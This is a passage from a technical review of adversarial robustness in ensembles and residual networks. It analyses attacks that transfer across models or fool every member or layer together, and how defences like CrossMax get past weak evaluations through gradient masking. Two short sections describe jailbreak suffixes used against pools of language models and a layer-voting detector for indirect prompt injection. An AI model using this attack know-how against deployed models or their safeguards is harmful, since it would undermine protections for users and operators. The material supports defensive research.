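This falls as 1/n whatever the value of g, so the depth exponent is 1 both when the halves are independent (g = 0) and when a mistake in the first half triples in the second (g = 3). A scaling law therefore can't show that layers work independently. Large connected components don't show that layers make the same errors either, because a layer that corrects an earlier layer's mistake also depends on that layer but reduces the error.

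Liu and colleagues allow for a similar arrangement, a weaker kind of compositional assembly in which layers form groups with different functions and extra depth mainly enlarges the groups. To illustrate this, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The space needle is in downtown", scrambled the landmark's embeddings, and restored the residual stream at one layer and token at a time. Restoring it at the landmark's tokens in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group, brought back the answer "Seattle". They also acknowledge that they did not derive their formula from first principles and can't rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

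Within each group, the recovery fluctuated from layer to layer, which Liu and colleagues interpret as noisy, redundant computation. The evidence is weak because it comes from one test sentence and one model. The smaller Pythia models rarely predicted "Seattle" even without scrambling. Restoring the stream at one layer also restores everything that earlier layers wrote, so recovery at many neighbouring layers doesn't show that each one repeated the same computation.

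Kim and Lim's results give the group picture some support. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have smaller connected components, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. Similar layers thus depend less on each other, as averaging within groups would require. In each Pythia model, the four-layer block with the strongest coordination lay within layers 1 to 8, and the block with the weakest came later. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B depend only weakly on one another.

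But neighbouring layers, which should often belong to the same group, had connected components more than half as large as the later layer's write. Any averaging within a group therefore combines layers that still influence each other. Groups may also include distant layers. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found that layers 0–2 and 19–27 of Qwen2.5-7B formed a single group by similarity. Kim and Lim's sets contained only neighbouring layers, so they leave most of the dependence between distant groups unmeasured.

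### The missing measurement

Neither study measured the correlation between different layers' errors in a language model. Researchers can easily measure this for separate models, because each gives a complete answer that they can score. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the avoidable loss of an ensemble's members into the part that combining them removes and the part that remains. The remaining part shrank faster as the models grew, so larger models shared a smaller proportion of their error. They also found that members disagreed less if they had trained together for longer before separating, and the layers of one network train together from start to finish.

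*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used linear probes to compare the errors of different models, and found positive correlations in all 498 combinations of model pair and dataset with one kind of probe and in 89% with another. This method is harder to apply to the layers of a single model, because a probe on a late layer reads a running sum that still contains most of what a probe on an early layer has read. The two probes' errors would be correlated even if the layers' own contributions were not.

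For small networks whose layers build on each other, Peng and colleagues convert the running sum into a prediction after each layer. They multiply each layer's change to the prediction by the number of layers and take the result as that layer's own answer. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three layers move the prediction from 0 to 3, then 7, then 11. The layers' own answers are 9, 12 and 12, with errors of −1, 2 and 2. The average product of errors from two different layers is zero, so on this input the whole squared error of 1 counts as disagreement.

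The same method can give a misleading result. If the first two layers do nothing and the third moves the prediction straight to 11, the three answers are 0, 0 and 33. The average product of two errors is −120, as if the layers were cancelling large errors, although only one of them changed the prediction. Learner collusion produces the same kind of spurious diversity. A convincing estimate for a language model would have to show, over many inputs, that each layer's scaled-up change is a useful prediction by itself. Peng and colleagues describe a rigorous split for large language models as an open problem.

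The existing evidence also comes from models that are small by current standards. The largest in Kim and Lim's study have about 7 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion.

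## Why one attack can fool every member

A majority vote guards against accidental errors because the members seldom make the same mistake on the same input. But an attacker searches for an input on which most members fail together, and needs only one, however rare such inputs are.

Inputs that fool every member of an ensemble can be a tiny fraction of all possible inputs and still be numerous. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, so an attacker who may change each number by up to 8 can choose from about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of it. Suppose only one version in 10¹⁰⁰ fools every member. Random noise would almost never produce one, but about 10³⁶⁸⁰ of them exist, and an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss towards them.

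### Shared and private weaknesses

A linear example shows how much averaging can help. Suppose that each member multiplies the numbers in an image by a list of weights, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "wolf" if the score is positive. Member i has the weights

wᵢ = u + vᵢ,

where u is the same for every member and has length 1, and vᵢ is private to member i and has length 2. The private parts are at right angles to u and to each other, so each member's weights have length √(1² + 2²) = 2.24.

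If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the score changes most when the move is directly along the weights, and the change then equals their length. A single member's score can therefore fall by up to 2.24. The average of M members has the weights u + (v₁ + … + v_M)/M, with length √(1 + 4/M):

| Members | Largest change in the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 1.12 |
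| 100 | 1.02 |
| no limit | 1 |

Averaging removes the weaknesses unique to each member but leaves the one they share. The square of the largest change, 1 + 4/M, equals the ensemble variance formula with s = 5 and r = 0.2, where r is now the cosine similarity between two members' weights. Averaging 16 members therefore reduces this square as much as averaging four independent ones, and no number of members reduces it more than five independent ones would.

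The attack lowers the average score of the 16 members by 1.12, which is 55 times the change that random noise of the same length typically causes. The noise changes the score by only about 0.02 because, in 3,072 dimensions, almost all of it is at right angles to the weights. Voting would not help, because the attack also lowers each member's own score by 1.12.

An attack built against only one member does less harm to the others. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an attack changes another linear model's score by the attack's size, times the length of the other model's weight vector, times the cosine similarity between the two models. In the example this is 1 × 2.24 × 0.2 = 0.45. An ensemble can thus resist an attacker who knows only one of its members. But an attack built against all 16 would lower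 the score of a model outside the ensemble by 0.89 if that model had the same shared part, because the private parts largely cancel out of the attack, as they did out of the average.

Real networks show the same pattern. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to fool three separately trained networks at once: the residual networks ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, and DenseNet-201, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They report results for two of the three members, and the altered photographs fooled each one 99.99% of the time. The photographs also fooled VGG19, a network outside the ensemble, 87% of the time. Photographs altered using ResNet-152 alone fooled VGG19 45% of the time, and those altered using DenseNet-201 alone fooled it 58% of the time.

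### What the theorem on voting assumes

Voting looks much stronger if the members fail independently under attack. Hsu and colleagues considered k members, each of which fails on an attacked input with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, then

chance that the vote fails ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

With p = 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.8. The bound is about 1 in 88,000 for 51 members and 1 in 6 billion for 101, so the chance of failure falls exponentially as the ensemble grows.

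Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The theorem treats the rule for altering inputs as fixed, but an attacker who knows the ensemble chooses the alteration that makes its members fail together, which creates the correlation that the theorem excludes. Single members can also have a high failure rate. Wu and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 whose weights they knew and succeeded on 99.9% of images.

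Hsu and colleagues also proved a bound for correlated failures. If the correlation between any two members' failures is at most ρ, the bound approaches

1 / (1 + (½ − p)² / (p(1 − p)ρ))

as the ensemble grows, instead of zero. With p = 0.2 this is 15% at ρ = 0.1 and 42% at ρ = 0.4. The second figure is worse than the 20% failure rate of a single member. These are upper limits, so a real vote may do better, but the theorem no longer guarantees much.

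Hsu and colleagues mainly propose switching models after an attack instead of taking a vote. They built many decision trees of nearly equal accuracy, attacked the best one, and tested the others on the altered inputs. The trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's generally did best, with rank correlations above 0.7 on four of six datasets. The attacker in this test knew only one tree, but switching remained feasible in a further test where the attacker targeted several. However, decision trees have no gradients to follow, and the defense relies partly on diverse models being hard to attack all at once. With neural networks, an attacker can target all the members together by adding their gradients.

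### Training members to have different weaknesses

Separately trained image classifiers tend to learn the same fragile cues. These patterns predict the label well, but people do not notice them and a small change to the image can reverse them. Around 2019, researchers began training ensemble members to have different weaknesses. They hoped to avoid the drawback of adversarial training, which improves robustness but usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples made against it throughout training.

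ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards members for assigning different probabilities to the wrong labels. For example, two members may both be confident that a photograph shows a wolf, but one ranks "husky" second and the other ranks "fox" second. GAL (gradient alignment loss), which Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced the same year, pushes the members' gradients with respect to the image in different directions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argued that neither kind of diversity addresses the weaknesses that members share, and that the resulting ensembles remained easy to fool.

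DVERGE trains the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. For example, it slightly changes a picture of a wolf until one layer of member A responds as it would to a picture of a husky. The picture still looks like a wolf, but member A will probably call it a husky, so the change has isolated a cue that member A relies on. The other members then learn to label this picture "wolf". The members take turns, so each one learns to resist the changes that mislead the others but doesn't have to resist changes made against itself. Yang and colleagues therefore aimed mainly to defend against attackers who cannot see the ensemble's weights and must transfer examples from a model of their own.

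An attacker who knows the weights of every member faces no such obstacle and can use an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. If a defence only hides useful gradients, which is called gradient masking, weak attacks will fail even though adversarial examples exist. Testers must therefore use strong attacks before they conclude that an ensemble is robust.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

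*TRS* (2021) sets out mathematically when an attack transfers. Suppose an attacker wants two models to call the same wolf a husky. The chance that an attack on the first model also works on the second is at most

(e₁ + e₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the attack is small enough for the denominator to be positive. Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, ℓ is the smallest loss that either assigns to the wrong label before the attack, and ε is the size of the attack. B is the greatest length of either model's gradient, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input, and β limits how fast the gradients change as the input moves. A model with a small β is called smooth.

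Making the gradients perpendicular has a small effect on this bound. It lowers S from 1 to 0, which reduces the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2) from 2 to 1.71. The reduction is small because a step along the diagonal between two perpendicular directions keeps 71% of its effect on each model, so an attacker can make progress against both at once.

Smoothness can matter more than the angle between the gradients. Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The bound is 8.0% for identical gradients and 7.2% for perpendicular ones. If the models are less smooth and βε² is 2.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 25%. When gradients change quickly, their directions at one image are a poor guide to their directions at a nearby one. Two models' decision boundaries can therefore lie very close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

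The TRS training method therefore penalises both similar gradients and the steepest gradients it can find near each training image. The following table shows how accurately several ensembles classified attacked CIFAR-10 images. An attack's size is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The one-step attack follows the gradient once. The 50-step attack, projected gradient descent, recomputes the gradient after every small step and keeps the total change within the allowed size.

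| Training method | One step, size 0.02 | 50 steps, size 0.01 | 50 steps, size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble with perpendicular gradients alone looked fairly robust against the one-step attack, but it got every image wrong under a 50-step attack half as large. ADP collapsed similarly. Both did better than TRS against the one-step attack, although TRS did best against the stronger attacks. TRS and DVERGE clearly did more than hide gradients, but against the 50-step attack of size 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, TRS still failed on about 85% of images and DVERGE on about 90%.

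### Ensemble defences in 2025 and 2026

More recent ensemble defences have gone back to adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods trained this way. It tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at size 0.031, or 8 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, ADP kept 36.1% of its answers correct, GAL 34.7%, TRS 39.1% and DVERGE 44.3%. All four did much better than in the table above, where none kept more than 15.1% correct against a smaller 50-step attack of size 0.02. The improvement presumably came from training the members on adversarial examples.

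Li and colleagues' own method, CEAT, reached 51.8%. If one of three members classifies an attacked image correctly and another does not, the third decides the vote, so CEAT trains the third member more heavily on that image. The members learn to make up for each other's errors, which separately trained members cannot do. Still, the best version failed on nearly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and on 72% of those from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The comparison includes no single adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show how much the ensembles gained from having several members.

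Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, made the members from a single network by pruning it in different ways. They chose combinations by a diversity score based on failures instead of disagreement:

diversity = 1 − (chance that two random members both fail) / (chance that one random member fails).

If two members each fail on 20% of attacked images, independently of each other, both fail on 4%, and the score is 1 − 0.04/0.2 = 0.8. The score is 0 if members always fail together and 1 if no two ever do. It is more relevant to defence than comparisons of gradients or second choices. But it applies only to the attacks used to measure it, and an attacker who knows which members were chosen can look for new inputs on which they fail together.

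### One gradient for all paths

A residual network is easier to attack than a set of separate models. Its paths all start from the same input, reuse the same blocks and end in one differentiable output. A single backward pass gives the gradient of that output, which is the sum of the gradients along every path, so the attacker doesn't need to know that the paths exist.

Many paths would help only if their gradients were nearly unrelated, which is unlikely because the paths share blocks. Suppose the gradients of two random paths had a cosine similarity of 0.5, like the correlation estimated earlier for errors that arise in the blocks. By the formula from the linear example, averaging even 18 quadrillion such paths would reduce the largest change in the score by only 29%.

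Wu and colleagues found that an attacker can even make use of the split into paths. Their Skip Gradient Method changes how the gradient passes back through each residual block. Ordinarily a block multiplies the gradient by 1 + J, where J is its matrix of derivatives. The new method uses

1 + γJ,

with γ between 0 and 1. A path through k blocks then counts γᵏ times as much as before. With γ = 0.2, a path through three blocks keeps only 0.8% of its usual weight, while the path that goes around every block keeps all of it. The attacker changes only the gradient, so the network itself computes the same answers as before.

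The researchers built adversarial examples against ResNet-152, with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, and tried them on other networks:

| Network attacked | Ordinary gradient | Skip Gradient Method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 itself | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| VGG19 | 45.0% | 79.9% |
| SENet-154 | 29.4% | 61.8% |
| Inception V3 | 26.6% | 57.2% |
| Inception V3 with adversarial training | 12.5% | 31.6% |

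The percentages are success rates on images that the source networks classified correctly before the attack. Transfer improved greatly, and the attack remained just as effective on ResNet-152 itself. Nearly any repeated gradient attack of this size succeeds against an undefended network, so the result on ResNet-152 alone isn't strong evidence that short paths share the whole network's weaknesses. A one-step attack, which is more informative, fooled ResNet-152 in 71.5% of cases with the ordinary gradient and 76.9% with the skip gradient. Giving short paths more weight in the gradient therefore made this attack slightly more effective against the full network too.

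In ResNet-152, an attack made by concentrating on short paths worked on the whole network and on networks with quite different designs. In an ensemble whose members have separate weaknesses, concentrating on a few members should instead make an attack less effective against the rest.

### Are skip connections the cause?

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to low-level features, such as edges and textures. Skip connections carry these features deep into the network, and different networks are likely to share them. Features formed after many blocks may be more specific to one network, so an attack that relies on them transfers less well. The method would then work somewhat like averaging in the linear example, by reducing the private part of the attack and keeping the shared part.

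Their evidence that skip connections themselves make attacks transferable is weaker. Adversarial examples from networks with more skip connections often transferred better, but those networks also differed in depth and design. With the Skip Gradient Method, attacks generated on ResNet-34 fooled Inception V3 43.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the deeper ResNet-50 and 38.4% for ResNet-101. Ordinary attacks generated on deeper residual networks also transferred less well to VGG19 than those generated on shallower ones.

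*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, supports a broader explanation. They applied the method to Inception V3, which has no skip connections but has parallel branches of different lengths. They reduced the gradient each time it passed through a layer with weights, so longer branches counted for less. The attack's success rate against another network, VGG16, rose from 29.7% to 45.4%. When the attack was built on a vision transformer, which has skip connections, the rate against VGG16 rose less, from 16.3% to 21.0%.

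The useful property thus seems to be having shorter routes, and skip connections are one kind. Removing the longer routes entirely does not work, because the gradient then carries too little information about the image. Wang and colleagues also found that as γ fell, the attack shifted from small local details towards features spread across the image. This does not fully fit an explanation based on low-level features, which are usually local. They illustrated the shift with only a few images, so it remains uncertain why short routes transfer better.

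### Making one network's paths more diverse

If ordinary paths share their weaknesses, training might make those weaknesses differ. In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) tried this by replacing each layer with several parallel versions and a random gate that selects one, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. They then trained different paths to resist each other's adversarial examples, much as DVERGE does with separate models. The aim was again mainly to stop attacks from transferring. Resisting transferred attacks is a weaker test than resisting an attacker who knows the finished network's weights.

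A different approach, described in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), adds random noise to the output of every residual block and averages several such networks. With adversarial training, the best ensemble correctly classified 85.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 57.9% under a 20-step gradient attack by an attacker who knew the weights. This does not show that the paths inside one network had become diverse, because the defence also used adversarial training and several whole networks. Random noise also makes the gradient vary from one run to the next. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many runs, so a test without this averaging may overstate the robustness.

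In both cases the researchers had to change the network or its training. Neither result suggests that an ordinary residual network resists attacks because it has many paths.

### Counting the attacks needed

Most tests report how often an attack fools one model, or how often it transfers to another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead ask how many different attacks it takes to break most of a group of models. For a given input and a pool of M models, they define

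systemic adversarial robustness = (smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a chosen share of the pool) / M.

A model counts as broken if at least one of the altered inputs fools it. Suppose the pool has 20 models and the goal is to break 85% of them, or 17. If one altered input fools all 17, the robustness is 1/20 = 0.05. If each of the 17 requires a different altered input, the robustness is 17/20 = 0.85. If no set of allowed inputs can break 17 models, the robustness is defined as 1.

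Finding the exact minimum number of altered inputs needed to fool enough of the models is generally impractical, so a greedy search estimates it. The search attacks the whole pool with one altered input, sets aside the models that input fools, and repeats the attack on the rest until enough have been fooled. The resulting count can be higher than the true minimum but never lower. If every attack fooled as many of the remaining models as possible, the count for 17 models would be at most 3.8 times the true minimum. Real attacks may miss weaknesses, and the resulting error has no general limit.

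The researchers first compared three pools of classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Models in the least diverse pool shared the same design, data and training procedure, and differed only in their random starting weights. Models in the middle pool shared a design but differed in data and training. The most diverse pool also mixed designs. Average accuracy was 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%, from least to most diverse. Fooling the most diverse pool took considerably more separate attacks than fooling the others when the researchers limited changes to each pixel to 0.05, and the pool kept its advantage when they allowed larger changes.

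Ensembles are often created by varying the models' starting weights, but here that gave less protection than varying their design. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the models in their pools as similarly robust when attacked one at a time, so testing single models would have missed most of the difference in protection.

The researchers then took 20 models from the most diverse pool and trained them further on 240,000 images of digits labelled by one teacher, an 18-layer residual network. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce another model's outputs. During this training, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models hardly changed. The students shared more weaknesses than before, although their designs still differed. The paths of a residual network have even more in common, since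 they share weights as well as training data and an objective.

The same happened in language models, where an attack was extra text added to a harmful request to make a model comply. In a pool of eight models from five developers, breaking every model took 5.41 different attacks on average. That average fell to 4.07 after the models trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.82 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied pool of six models, it fell from 3.26 to 3.07 and then to 1.73.

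Extra training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, which may explain some of this decline. In a pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but the pool's systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, so the models probably also became more alike in their weaknesses.

Counting the attacks needed to fool a set of models requires each model to give its own answer. The blocks of an ordinary residual network do not give their own answers, so researchers would first have to attach a classifier to each layer.

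## Using intermediate layers as a vote against attacks

A linear probe makes a layer more like a member of an ensemble, because it turns the layer's activations into a complete prediction. If probes on many layers of a single residual network vote on the answer, an attacker must change enough of their predictions to alter the result.

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) built an early version of this vote from the last five layers of trained image networks, using simple statistical classifiers instead of linear probes. Each layer ranked all 1,000 ImageNet categories twice, once from its positive responses and once from its negative ones. A category earned one point for every category ranked below it, and the category with the most points became the prediction. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) tested the idea most directly, measuring how attacks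 on one layer affect the others and then using the result to build a defence.

### Attacking one layer at a time

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, adapted it to CIFAR-10, froze its weights and trained linear probes on its layers, numbered 0 to 53. They first attacked the network's final classification on 128 images, changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, and the probability of the attacker's label rose only there. For example, if an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the probes on earlier layers mostly do not make the same mistake.

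Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked the probes themselves, at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. The attacked probe's accuracy dropped to zero, and probes at similar depths also became less accurate. The layers fell roughly into an early, a middle and a late group, and attacks on one group mostly did not transfer to the other two. They call this lack of transfer adversarial layer decorrelation.

A probe responds only to certain directions in the state, so an attack can move the state along the directions that matter to one probe and leave those that matter to a later probe almost unchanged. The result is somewhat surprising because the running sum carries early changes forward and nearby layers have very similar states on normal inputs.

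The three groups amount to far fewer than 54 separate voters, and probes on early layers are less accurate even on ordinary images.

### How CrossMax combines the votes

The defence first reduces each 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges these versions to full size, and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 channels instead of the usual three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small movements of the eye, which keep changing the image that reaches the brain.

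Probes on the network's layers then vote. A plain average of their scores would be easy to exploit, because an attacker could push one layer's score for the wrong label high enough to outweigh all the others. CrossMax, the replacement, has three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
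3. For each label, take the median of the layers' scores, or the third highest when the voters are layers of one network. The label with the highest result wins.

In the following example, an attack has made layer C extremely confident that a wolf is a husky. Each cell gives the original score, the score after the first step and the score after the second.

| | Wolf | Husky | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
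| Layer A | 6 → 0 → 0 | 4 → −2 → −2 | 1 → −5 → −2 |
| Layer B | 5 → 0 → 0 | 4 → −1 → −1 | 2 → −3 → 0 |
| Layer C | 2 → −12 → −12 | 14 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −13 → −10 |
| Median after both steps | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging the original scores would give 7.3 for "husky" and 4.3 for "wolf", so the attack on layer C alone would succeed. CrossMax chooses "wolf" instead. After its first step, no score can exceed zero, however high it was originally.

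The second step is harder to justify. It is meant to stop a label from winning through one layer's unusually high score, but it also raises labels that no layer ranks first, such as "fox" here. In a test with ten separately trained networks and attacks of 4 levels, 22% of answers stayed correct when the two steps were applied in this order. Only 4% stayed correct without either step, and none did when the order was reversed.

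### The claimed robustness

The table shows accuracy at 8 levels under the AutoAttack variant for randomised defences. None of the first four versions had adversarial training.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With a vote among layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three saved versions of one network, no layer vote | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three networks, each with a layer vote | 71.9% | 48.2% |
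| Best earlier model, with adversarial training | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Light adversarial training raised the totals to 78.1% and 51.3%, above the best earlier results on both datasets.

The layer vote appeared to add 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. However, combining three saved versions of one network with CrossMax, without a layer vote, helped more. Adding the layer vote to a group of three then made little difference. The rise from 68.0% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10 could be chance, because each CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images and has a standard error of about 4 points.

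The three saved versions came from the last three passes through the training data in a single run. They were nearly the same network and should have shared most of their weaknesses, so ensemble theory predicts little benefit from combining them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called the gain somewhat surprising. It suggests that the improvement came from CrossMax making the attack harder to carry out, not from combining members with different weaknesses.

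They had two reasons to believe the robustness was real. When they allowed large changes to an image, attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures instead of noise. One attack drew an edge down a pear to divide it into two apples. They also replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain mean in one CIFAR-100 model. The model's accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1% but did not collapse. However, this test left the random noise and the two subtractions in place, so it could not rule out that these were hindering the attack.

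### Gradient masking and the re-evaluation

A fragile defence can look robust if its gradient is noisy, nearly flat or misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Tiwari and colleagues list five earlier ImageNet defences whose claimed accuracy under attack ranged from 28% to 86%. In better tests, accuracy fell to 0% for four of them and 0.1% for the fifth.

The wolf example shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. The score of −1 for "husky" comes entirely from layer B, and the score for "wolf" stays at zero as long as layers A and B both rank it first. The gradient for "husky" against "wolf" therefore gives no information about how to change layers A and C. Once the attack alters layer B, a different layer may supply the median, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this as an advantage, because the attacker must keep switching to a different layer.

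Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found clear signs of the problem. The loss spiked sharply with slight changes to the image, which makes its gradient a poor guide for an attack. The evaluation also passed only 60% of unit tests, which check whether an attack can find adversarial examples known to exist.

They got around the masking by replacing CrossMax with a plain mean and attacking that version of the defence. The mean depends on every layer, so its gradient shows how to move all of them together. Images that fool the mean tend to fool CrossMax too, because both use the same probes. In the study's February 2025 revision, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These results come from 100 test images, so each of the lower figures has a standard error of about 3 points.

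The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, partly because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and should have kept each pixel within 8 levels of its original value, but each round measured that limit from the previous round's result. The total change reached about 16 levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and could have reached 160 after 20, enough to obscure the image with noise. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the mistake in December 2024.

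Fort also pointed out that they had tested a demonstration version of the defence. In Fort's preliminary test, a stronger version that used all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Some of the successful attacks also seemed to change what people saw. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. If this is common, the usual score counts some reasonable answers as failures, but two images and a short list of labels are weak evidence.

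Researchers already had reason to doubt standard tests of ensembles. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that the leading attacks could not reliably evaluate ensemble defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) later explained that AutoAttack does not show how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence is now one of 46 in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defences on their own.

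### Attacking all the layers together

Even if layers disagree when an attacker targets one of them, they may agree when the attacker targets them all. In the layer-by-layer experiment, the researchers designed each attack to fool a single probe, without optimizing it to affect the others. An attacker targeting the vote would look for a change that misleads many probes at once.

Suppose the probes form three groups whose gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and that a change of size 1 is just enough to fool one group. An attack on one group has no effect on the other two, so the layers look perfectly decorrelated. But a change that points equally along all three gradients has 1/√3, or 58%, of the effect on each group that a change of the same size aimed at that group alone would have, so it fools all three at a size of √3, or about 1.7. Fooling two groups, which is enough for a majority,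 takes a change of size √2, or about 1.4.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests are consistent with this. Without the multi-resolution input, the network's last layer lost its accuracy under attacks of about 3 levels. A plain average of all the layers' scores also failed at about 3 levels, even though attacks on single layers had not carried over between groups. CrossMax kept some accuracy at 5 levels. If 3 levels are enough to fool one group, fooling all three takes 1.7 times as much, or about 5 levels, which is less than the 8 an attacker may use.

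The defence's failure doesn't cast doubt on the layer-by-layer measurements, because they concern a different kind of attack. Some of the accuracy that remained in the re-evaluation may be real. By comparison, an ordinary ensemble of ten networks fell to about 0% at the same attack size. But an even stronger attack might reduce the remaining accuracy further, and much of that accuracy may come from the multi-resolution input.

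### Using disagreement to detect attacks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also suggested using disagreement between layers to detect images that someone has tampered with. This is easier than recovering the right answer, because a detector only has to check whether the layers' activations fit together as usual.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind. They trained small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last layer's. Attacks often disturb the activations sharply at only a few layers, which makes some reconstructions unusually poor. A second check measures how much the network's answer changes when the image changes slightly. On a 110-layer residual network, the combined detector ranked an image altered by AutoAttack as more suspicious than an ordinary one 99.99% of the time.

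The system was much weaker when the attacker knew about the detector. Yun and colleagues designed attacks of up to 8 levels to both mislead the classifier and avoid detection, and set the detector to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. The system withstood only 21–23% of these attacks, even though the attacker's two aims conflicted. For 99.8% of the adversarial images they examined, the gradient for fooling the classifier pointed partly against the gradient for making the reconstructions look normal. An attacker can thus often achieve both aims even when the gradients partly oppose each other, which is harder than when they are perpendicular.

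The detector did better when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, and together they withstood about 93% of the attacks. This figure counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so it leaves out any accuracy on unattacked images lost through adversarial training. The detector also worked against an attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs. One such attack left an undefended network with 5.5% accuracy, but the system with the detector withstood 97.6% of attempts. *GraphRectify* (2026), which describes another detector based on intermediate activations, also treats attacks designed with knowledge of the detector as the essential test.

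Layer voting has also reached language models. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use it to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. Their system, AEGIS, places a linear detector on each of several middle layers and raises an alarm if enough of them vote for one. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, it missed at most 0.2% of the attacks of any type and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. (The paper's text gives 0.29%, but its accuracy figures match 2.9%.)

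Their argument for voting uses the independence assumption from ensemble theory. If n layers vote, each with a false-alarm rate of β, and an alarm requires a share q of the votes, then

chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(q − β)²).

For seven layers with false-alarm rates of 10% and a requirement of four votes, the bound on the vote's false-alarm rate is 4.5%, and the exact rate for independent layers is 0.3%. If the layers always raised false alarms together, the vote's rate would still be 10%. The bound doesn't cover missed attacks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may not be independent, which would make it too optimistic. They assume that the attacker cannot see the model's weights, and they ran the attacks with standard settings instead of adapting them to AEGIS. The results therefore don't show how well the vote would detect an attack that targets all the voting layers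 at once.

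## How transformers compensate for removed components

If one classifier in an ensemble of five breaks, the other four output exactly what they did before. The ensemble stays accurate because the remaining votes were already good enough, which is passive redundancy. Transformers can also keep their answers right through self-repair, which ordinary ensembles lack. When an earlier component is missing, later layers may change their output and make up for part of the loss.

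### Direct effect and self-repair

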